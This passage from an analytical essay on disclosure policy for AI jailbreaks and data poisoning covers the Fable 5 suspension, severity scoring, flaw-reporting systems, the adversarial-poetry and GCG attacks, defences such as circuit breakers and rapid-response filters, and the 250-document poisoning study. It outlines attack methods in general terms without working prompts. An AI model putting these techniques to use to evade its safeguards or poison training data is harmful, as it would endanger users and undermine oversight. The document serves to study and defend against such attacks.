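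Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, as Fortune (2026) reported.

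That evening, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

#### Whether it was a jailbreak

Anthropic showed the Amazon researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. She described the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

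Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse for defence. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so most of the others were relying on what she and Anthropic said about it.

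Government officials said the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique a narrow potential jailbreak that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

After further testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic had set the filters to block many probably harmless requests so that it could be more certain of catching dangerous ones. It concluded that the technique had got the model to do only routine defensive work that fell within this safety margin.

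By the usual definition, the Amazon technique was probably a jailbreak, because the researchers changed their request and got help that the filters were meant to block. Moussouris has a good argument that the help was legitimate, but a filter that blocks legitimate work can still be bypassed. The more important disagreement was about how much the bypass would help an attacker. Anthropic's tests suggest it would help very little, although the company had an obvious interest in that result.

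#### The fix and the embargo that failed

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company acknowledged that the filter would also interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often, the kind of side effect CSET had described. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Anthropic had taken less than three weeks to block one technique, with help from the government and Amazon and with its main product offline.

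Amazon had told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure requires, and had published nothing, but it still set off a crisis within days of the model's release. A researcher and a developer can agree on when the public will learn about a flaw, but that agreement is of limited use if someone tells the government before they have settled how serious the flaw is. Companies might also become warier of inviting reports if they thought a minor one could take a product offline.

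Governments have a legitimate reason to want early warning of a dangerous jailbreak. CNAS recommends that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, set up a standing process to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and judge how serious they are. The agencies would also authorise public disclosure. CNAS sets no deadline for that decision, so if the process covered academic research, a conference paper could wait indefinitely for approval.

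The need for a common standard soon became clearer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, compared this to the pattern that had forced Fable 5 offline. But according to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the government restricted it.

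### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared way to judge jailbreaks. The draft that Anthropic published, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
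- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if the developer has no quick fix. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the level stays at 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

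Under the last criterion, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0, while one that is already public gets the full score. Publishing a paper can therefore raise the severity of the attack it describes. A reviewer could use the scale to estimate this effect. Publication would not change the level for a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing new, but it could raise the level considerably for one that gives experts a large advantage and would otherwise take months of specialist work to find.

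The draft covers only cyberattacks. If companies score their own models, they will still have an incentive to be lenient, but the scale will let outsiders see which of the four scores they disagree with.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer this programme to the ones with non-disclosure agreements. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme does not pay researchers, and it excludes jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the different treatment of cyber and weapons jailbreaks to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension, since weapons jailbreaks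 are not obviously less serious.

### One report for several companies

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) announced a 34-author paper on reporting AI flaws, which called for standard forms, legal protection for researchers and shared infrastructure. Some of the researchers later built FLARE-AI, a free reporting system, and released it on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 came back.

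Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the system directs those cases to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. The system then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format and suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive it. The reporter can send it to any of them or download it.

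Researchers could send their reports to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says CERT/CC staff will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on a dozen products would then have help identifying and contacting the developers.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped the team improve the form. But Longpre and colleagues leave it to future studies to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster action. FLARE-AI also cannot force a company to reply or fix anything.

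Telling more people makes an embargo harder to keep. If a researcher sends a report to 12 organisations and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent. That is about the same as the chance that someone else finds the flaw within 90 days, if rediscoveries happen once a year on average. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not keep the reports, but the recipients do. A researcher with a dangerous jailbreak might therefore sensibly send the working prompts only to developers who need them and a general description to everyone else.

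Poisoning is harder to fit into this system. Longpre and colleagues plan to extend it to flaws that spread through shared training data, but the first version does not fully support such flaws. Someone who discovered another cheap way to poison a public dataset could file a report, but would probably still have to find out who had downloaded the data and warn them separately.

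## The case for holding attacks back, or writing fewer of them

Coordinated disclosure delays an attack's publication, but the attack still becomes public. Some researchers think that certain attacks should never become fully public, and that authors should share the dangerous parts only with vetted people. A separate complaint is that researchers write too many jailbreak papers, and that most of them teach nothing new.

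### An idea borrowed from software security

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from that field. A University of Washington team published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of the students objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because security researchers often wait only about a month.

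Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount this history in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and argue that publishing software flaws often helps defenders for reasons that may not apply in other fields. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may also have found the flaw already, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

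Door locks lack most of these advantages. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier exposed the weakness in Clipper, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

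Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that people often misuse AI to exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than software. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. But Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science, so a paper could reduce security overall and still be worth publishing.

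They were writing before ChatGPT, mostly about AI as a tool for deceiving people. A jailbreak is closer to a software flaw than GPT-2 was, because a company can usually change the model. However, the harm happens outside the model. A new filter may stop the next person from getting help with a fraud, but it does not make the victims harder to fool.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would have known without the paper, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the technique themselves or learn it from one another. If they would have done neither, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether they could use the published version. That depends on whether attackers read research, whether the paper contains everything they need, and whether they can turn knowledge meant for defence into an attack.

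A published attack most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a paper. The idea may help strong researchers who had not thought of it, the code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. AI agents that rebuild jailbreaks from papers, like those Fang and colleagues tested, extend the zone to less skilled people, because a reader who cannot program may now be able to use a written method.

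For defenders, publication matters in similar ways. They may already know about the problem, or be unable to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe add three further factors:

- how many more people will work on a solution once the research is public
- whether an effective solution exists, or the weakness is built into the fundamentals of the system
- how difficult and expensive it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

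Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They exclude the argument, which researchers often make, that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. An author could fairly object that being the only one to hold back may protect nobody and give a rival the credit. A conference can follow the advice more easily because it can apply one rule to all its authors, though it has little power over people who post a preprint and never submit it.

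### Three attacks compared

If researchers find a prompt that makes one company's hosted model stop refusing, anyone who can paste text can use it, although acting on the model's reply may take skills and materials that the prompt does not supply. The company can protect every customer at once with a new filter, much as it could patch ordinary software, so the framework favours publishing after a private warning. If the filter would block only that prompt and not others found by the same method, the researchers have good reason to describe the weakness but withhold any program that searches for new prompts.

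Now suppose they find a cheap way to retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses. The developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the finding mainly helps protect future models. It could still be valuable, because a developer deciding whether to release its next model needs to know how easily someone could undo the safety training. The developer needs the result, the cost and perhaps the method, but it does not need the retrained model to be public. Publishing that model would help anyone who can run it, including people without the expertise or computing power to use the method. The framework therefore gives a strong reason to keep the retrained model private, unless similar ones are already easy to find.

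The attack by Carlini and colleagues on public image datasets is a better candidate for publication. Buying expired web addresses was cheap and took no rare skill, so somebody else could have thought of it. The maintainers had an effective partial remedy, and publicity could encourage developers to switch it on. However, a list of addresses still for sale would have helped attackers far more than anyone already warned privately. Poisoned text on the open web is harder to judge, because nobody maintains the web as a whole. Developers must know about the danger before they will look for such text, but they do not need public samples that their filters are known to miss.

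The framework has no weights or threshold, so two reviewers could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. It is more useful for deciding which parts of a paper to withhold, though that decision depends heavily on what attackers can already do, which reviewers may know little about.

### Forms of restricted release

The simplest method is redaction, which *ADVERSA* and *DoubtProbe* both used. It requires no ongoing work, but readers who need the missing material have to ask for it.

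In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, withholds its prompts and the models' replies and describes its jailbreak template only in general terms. Researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for more, but the lab decides each case "solely at our discretion", so it could turn away a critic.

An independent panel could make these decisions more fairly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed expert panels to help with publication decisions, and suggested that peer reviewers set a higher bar for papers they judge riskier. It also recommended keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, including the subfield and the authors' institutions. This record would help outsiders see whether reviewers treated some groups more harshly than others.

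A benchmark can keep its attacks secret and publish only the scores. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this with its jailbreak test. Version 0.5 tried several families of attack on 39 text models, and 35 of the models received lower grades than without the attacks. Their safety scores fell by an average of almost 20 percentage points. MLCommons does not publish the attack strings because they could help malicious users. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test.

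The protection is incomplete, because anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the prompts to its operator. Secrecy also makes the scores harder to check. MLCommons used an AI model to grade the replies, with a false unsafe rate of 29.7 per cent and a false safe rate of 17.1 per cent. It used the same grader with and without the attacks, so some of the errors may cancel out, but outsiders cannot rerun the test to check. The published results did not name the models, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer one, though MLCommons planned to identify models in version 1.0.

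### The poems nobody may read

Withholding prompts is awkward when the paper's title gives away the method. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that many models answered harmful requests written as verse. The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending with an explicit instruction, and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62 per cent of the replies were unsafe, with a range from zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

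The team then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 test prompts from MLCommons into verse. Unsafe replies rose from 8 per cent for the original prose to 43 per cent for the poems. This is better evidence that verse makes the difference, because Bisconti and colleagues give no success rate for prose versions of the 20 handwritten requests. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to the verse than to the prose.

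The researchers published none of the 20 poems. Instead, they printed a harmless poem about a baker that ends by asking how to make a layered cake. They described the instructions they gave DeepSeek-R1 but did not reproduce them. They did publish the success rates for each model and each type of request, which would show an attacker which ones to try first.

Prandi told The Verge that the poems were too dangerous to release, but also that they were something "almost everybody can do" (Landymore, *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*). If Prandi is right about how easy they are to write, Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives little reason to hide them. Federico Pierucci, another member of the team, told DW that no specialist had written the prompts (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025). Within weeks, other researchers had applied the idea in Portuguese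 (*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, 2025).

A better argument for withholding these particular poems is that eight of the 20 asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the researchers knew how well each one worked across 25 models. An attacker could write similar poems but would have to find out which were effective. That argument does not apply to every poem, and the team could have released some of the less dangerous ones.

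The security specialist Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision and wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that the researchers should release their data. A reader added that the critic David Gerard regarded the paper as marketing. Seven of the ten authors list an affiliation with DexAI, a company that sells services related to ethical AI. A company can benefit from publicity about a discovery too dangerous to share, so although the affiliation does not make the results wrong, it is another reason to let outsiders check them.

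Readers can check some claims without the poems because the results table is public. Bisconti and colleagues write that the Claude models failed 45 to 55 per cent of the time on the handwritten set, but their table gives rates of 45, 35 and 10 per cent. Readers cannot check whether a poem asked for the same thing as the original prompt, or whether the replies would have been of any use to a criminal. The scoring rules could count a reply as unsafe if the model merely went along with a harmful request. Reviewers could settle these questions by reading a sample of poems and replies in confidence.

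Bisconti and colleagues do not say whether they told the nine companies before publishing. They may have, but a reviewer could not tell from the paper. The ACL's rule would require a record of any contact, including the dates.

The warning about poetic jailbreaks spread without the poems, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents recorded the result in *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025). A later study, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for the jailbreak to work, so developers probably cannot block it by looking for rhyme. Developers will need many examples to make models refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar styles, but they can write those examples themselves.

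### Too many jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay in ICLR's 2025 blog track, Rando argues against most new jailbreak papers, whether or not they are dangerous. The first jailbreaks showed that changing the input could get around a model's refusals. Later work introduced new methods such as GCG, which automatically searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. Since then, Rando argues, the field has come to resemble the contest for better scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. A typical paper changes a known attack slightly and reports that it works 5 per cent more often.

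As evidence, Rando notes that researchers still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors. This suggests that the successors have added little, although researchers may also keep using the original to compare new results with earlier ones.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data into a part of its memory than will fit. After a well-known article explained how to exploit these flaws, the influential papers found fundamentally different ways to exploit them or ways to defend against them, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers with another example.

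Rando gives three tests for a jailbreak paper at a main conference:

- It should uncover a weakness in a model or defence that people claim is robust, using requests that the model's rules actually forbid.
- It should not repeat a known weakness with another fictional scenario, another way of encoding the request, or a small change that gets past the latest patch.
- It should explore new threats in new kinds of system, such as models that handle images or act as agents.

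The poetry paper would have trouble passing the second test. Bisconti and colleagues classify their attack as a stylistic disguise, a known type of jailbreak, and attribute its success to the known failure of safety training to carry over to unfamiliar wording. But the attack needs only one message, a model can write the poems automatically, and they found very large differences between companies. A reviewer could reasonably value those measurements without regarding the jailbreak as new.

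Reviewers can apply Rando's tests without an ethics flag, since they already judge whether papers are original. But the tests can favour the attacks that most need caution. A new role-play scenario gives attackers little they do not already have. The first successful attack on a well-defended model would pass Rando's first test, and for the same reason it could be very useful to a criminal. A reviewer who also considered Shevlane and Dafoe's factors might reject the role-play paper as uninteresting and accept the other on condition that its prompts stayed private.

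The ICLR Blogposts version of the essay records three replies from other researchers. Some doubted that people can judge the value of their own work, since everyone tends to think their paper is the one worth writing, and wanted reviewers to help judge it. Rando agrees that this is a problem and recommends discussing a project with outside reviewers and colleagues while planning it. By the time a conference reviewer sees a dull paper, its authors have already spent months on it.

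Others replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems where possible. Neither side offers evidence about how many of them go on to do more important work.

The remaining reply was that models are becoming harder to jailbreak. Rando agrees that they are in practice, but attributes most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many components, not to a solution to the underlying problem. People have broken all of these systems in some way, and the systems' secrecy makes progress harder to measure.

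Another objection is that an attack that adds little on average can matter a great deal for a particular model, and researchers may not know which model until they try it. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, one jailbreak usually worked on a model that resisted most of the others. This is a good reason to collect variations on known attacks, but not necessarily to publish a conference paper about each one. MLCommons invites people to contribute new techniques to its benchmark, which could use them without publishing the prompts. Researchers would probably get less credit for this than for a paper, so conferences and employers would have to value such contributions more.

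### Weaknesses in cryptography

Companies sometimes decide to withhold an attack before any reviewer sees it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, though they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

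VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the talks had continued in private since the summer. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, but that it was unclear whether all of them did.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing such research but supports care over disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that neither national borders nor a few AI laboratories can be relied on to contain mathematical discoveries. Two of the companies, by their own account, found weaknesses independently, which supports the point about containment.

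Anthropic publishes some attacks on cryptography. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most jailbreaks, because defenders can protect themselves without knowing the attack, by moving to newer standards that are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. A company defending against a jailbreak usually needs the prompts or a good description of the method. But replacing cryptography across the internet is slow, so the findings may have to stay secret for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

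Withholding the details also had a drawback. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards. People online speculated that widely used encryption was completely broken and that banks might be vulnerable within weeks. Independent reviewers could have checked the companies' reassurance without publishing the attack, but the companies and the government had made the decision between themselves.

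## Do published attacks lead to better defences?

The case for publishing attacks, whether at once or after an embargo, depends largely on defenders using them well. A developer could patch one attack by blocking the prompts in the paper, or build a defence against the whole class so that new prompts made by the same method fail too. Researchers could also use the attack to test other defences and find the weak ones before anyone relies on them.

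A patch and a broader defence both stop the published attack. Telling them apart requires generating new prompts with the same method and testing them. A private report gives a developer everything it needs to write a patch, so a patch alone does not show that publication was necessary.

### What happened after GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* on 27 July 2023. The paper introduced GCG, an automatic search method that researchers try to beat in many later jailbreak papers. The search needs an open-weight model because it uses the model's internal calculations. GCG adds a string of text to a forbidden request and alters the string piece by piece, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The finished strings look mostly like nonsense, yet many also worked on commercial chatbots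 whose internals the researchers could not see.

The success rates are now only of historical interest. Zou and colleagues tried several strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 87 per cent of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 66 per cent to Google's PaLM 2, 47 per cent to GPT-4 and 2 per cent to Anthropic's Claude 2.

Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attacks earlier in the week. The paper came out on a Thursday, so the companies had at most a few days' notice, while the ACL's current rule would have required 30 days. OpenAI thanked the researchers, Anthropic said it was looking for ways to block such attacks, and Google said it would keep improving its safeguards.

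The researchers released the method and the code. They published some of the strings and withheld others to limit misuse, though Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that people could create "as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time.

On the project's website, Zou and colleagues argued that their techniques were simple, that similar ones had appeared before, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. Their own experiments only partly support this. Their method, GCG, was a modest change to earlier methods, and they compared it with an adapted version of one of these, AutoPrompt. On the open-weight model Vicuna, each method produced a string that worked on 98 per cent of new requests. On Meta's Llama 2, which was harder to attack, GCG's string worked on 84 per cent and AutoPrompt's on 35 per cent.

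Zou and colleagues had warned the companies, so they expected some of the attack strings they published to stop working after a while. They doubted that anyone knew how to fix the underlying problem, so they did not count on a defence against this whole class of attacks.

The paper seems to have become influential without a conference accepting it. Its authors revised it in December 2023, and Kolter's publication list, which runs into 2024, includes it only as a preprint. Ethics reviewers could have done little anyway, since the code was public from the first day. In a later article on the website of their company Gray Swan, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the researchers count more than 400 citations in under a year and describe a "gold rush" of work on jailbreaks and defences. However, citations measure attention, and Rando's complaint about repetitive jailbreak papers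 applies to much of the same work.

#### The defences built or tested against it

One early defence against GCG was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. GCG's strings are improbable, so the filter has a good chance of catching them. But other attacks produce ordinary-looking sentences that can get past it, as Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response*.

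Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. The random changes may stop a carefully tuned attack string from working while leaving an ordinary question understandable. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tested SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter against GCG and PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model complies.

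One doctoral thesis presents the defence SmoothLLM, the attack PAIR, and JailbreakBench, a shared test for attacks and defences. PAIR needed an average of 34 seconds and about three cents' worth of queries to find a jailbreak, whereas GCG, an earlier attack, needed specialised hardware. The burst of research that followed GCG therefore produced defences and better tests, but also made some attacks cheaper.

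Zou, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper, later worked with others on a more ambitious defence. Their paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, appeared at NeurIPS 2024, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. A circuit breaker interferes with the internal activity that leads a model to produce harmful text. The model may still treat a disguised request as harmless, but it should fail to write the dangerous answer.

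The defence held up well against GCG. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, even with full access to the model. The same paper presents a newer attack that succeeded 25 per cent of the time, although it had been developed on a different model. Peng and colleagues write that people had publicly broken the defence within hours of its release.

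A defence that stops three-quarters of a strong attack's attempts is still useful, but it would be a mistake to treat 2.5 per cent as the risk. GCG is now a minimum test. A defence that fails it is clearly weak, but passing it gives little assurance about attacks designed later. Since many researchers still use the original GCG, a reviewer who sees a very low attack success rate should check which attacks the authors tried.

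### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

Peng and colleagues assumed that no model will resist every jailbreak, and asked how quickly a developer could respond to a new one. They chose six published types of attack and gave their defences one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, applied to different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations to train a filter that reads a prompt before the main model does.

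The researchers tested the filter in front of three models, including GPT-4o. The success rate of new attacks of the types it had seen fell more than 240-fold. The researchers also prepared variants to imitate an attacker who adapts, such as requests hidden in a different kind of code from the one the filter had seen. The success rate of these variants fell more than 15-fold. The filter barely increased refusals of the ordinary requests in the test.

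The study also shows the difference between patching known attacks and defending against a whole class of them. One of the five methods it compared blocked prompts that matched particular text patterns. This reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but did much worse on the variants. The trained filter was effective mainly because of the imitations. Without them, attacks of both kinds got through 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the researchers generated as many imitations as they could.

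A 15-fold reduction may not stop a persistent attacker. Suppose half of an attacker's attempts worked before the filter was added. Afterwards, one in 30 would work, and 30 independent attempts would give the attacker a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. For the familiar attacks, with a 240-fold reduction, that chance would be about 6 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and a company can close the account of somebody who keeps trying.

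Peng and colleagues consider rapid response most suitable where a single failure does little damage, because the developer must see an attack before learning from it. If one reply could help someone build a weapon, the filter may come too late. They also assume that the developer can recognise harmful replies after sending them, and warn that attackers who know how the system works may design attacks around it.

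The study is good evidence that examples of attacks help defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing them. All six attacks came from public research, and the harmful requests came from a collection introduced in the GCG paper, so open publication made the experiment easier. But a company needs only a handful of examples to do the same, and could get them from a private report, a reward programme or its own users' traffic. Peng and colleagues recommend reward programmes and disclosure to developers for this purpose. Publication matters more to a small company that runs an open-weight model, has few users to learn from and receives no reports.

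### When stronger tests break a defence

The circuit breaker's history is fairly typical. In their 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The tools that protect artists' pictures have fared similarly.

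In the older field of image classification, researchers have published attacks and defences for over a decade. Peng and colleagues cite Carlini's verdict that thousands of papers had brought only "limited progress", and note that existing attacks, once properly tuned, often defeated new defences. Publishing attacks therefore does not seem to be enough to produce good defences.

Part of the problem is that researchers do not always use the testing methods that earlier papers recommend. The defence that IEEE S&P accepted in 2024 did not follow the established evaluation guidance, and it failed when one line of its test code was changed. Carlini adds that the paper contained mathematically impossible claims. After hearing about the bug, the researchers proposed an extra component to stop that particular attack. Reviewers could have asked earlier whether anyone had attacked the defence with full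 knowledge of how it worked.

A paper that breaks a defence may protect people even if no better defence follows. A company that learns that a filter is weak can limit what the model behind it is allowed to do, or delay a release. This benefit would not show up as a lower attack success rate. It is probably the best-supported benefit of publishing attacks, because outsiders have repeatedly found failures that the people who proposed and reviewed a defence missed.

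The benefit of publishing an attack depends on someone publicly describing how the defence failed, because customers and other researchers also rely on published defences. It depends much less on releasing working prompts. A researcher could report that an adapted attack defeated a filter nine times out of ten, explain the weakness in general terms and let a few reviewers check the prompts.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

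Defences against poisoning are sometimes easier to trace back to a published attack. LightShed, for example, depended on the release of Nightshade and similar tools.

The 250-document experiment, which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, is less directly connected to defences. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more malicious documents.

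Anthropic acknowledged that the result might encourage attackers, but thought that defenders would gain more. It argued that defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it, and that they should not be caught off guard by an attack they had believed impossible. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a company's training data, and that knowing how many documents to write does not solve this.

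The last argument is reasonable for an attacker who already planned to poison a model, but less convincing for someone who had dismissed the idea because they thought it would take millions of documents. That person learns from the study that trying might be worthwhile, at least for a simple behaviour.

The chance to inspect the training data is also of limited help, because poisoned documents can be too rare to find by reading a random sample. If 250 documents in a training set of 100 million were poisoned, a developer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding even one. The developer needs to search for suspicious patterns, such as an unusual phrase that many unrelated pages share. Testing the finished model is similarly difficult because the testers do not know the trigger.

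The hash checks that dataset maintainers adopted after Carlini and colleagues' earlier study would also not help much here, because a document that contained poison from the start would pass them.

The 250-document result is most clearly useful for testing defences. Researchers who believed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data might test a defence by poisoning 1 per cent of the training set, which would be a million documents in a set of 100 million. A method that detects a million strange documents could easily miss 250, so a reviewer can now ask for a test with a small fixed number. Such a test is harder and more realistic, but the result does not show how to build a defence that passes it.

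### How well current models resist jailbreaks

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four commercial models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It broke known jailbreaks into components, then used software to recombine them and send several hundred thousand prompts. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker using this software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks.

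Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one that worked on Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who relies on the software to find jailbreaks. FAR.AI reports that for some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, which also suggests that a model with a high price on the leaderboard has limited protection against skilled testers. The leaderboard is better at showing which companies have dealt with known attacks.

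MLCommons' October 2026 benchmark of open-weight models found a similar gap. Maple and colleagues used 264 harmful requests and 11 known attacks, taken from published papers, practitioners' reports and contributions from the public. In the three smaller models, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points. The average rise for all eight models was under 8 points, so the rate in the five larger models must have changed very little on average.

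The larger models may be more robust, but Maple and colleagues point out that a model may fail to understand a disguised request. If it instead refuses because it recognises the style of a jailbreak, it could also refuse harmless questions in that style and might miss harmful ones in a new style. Its resistance would then be closer to a collection of patches than to a general defence.

### Did the papers cause the improvement?

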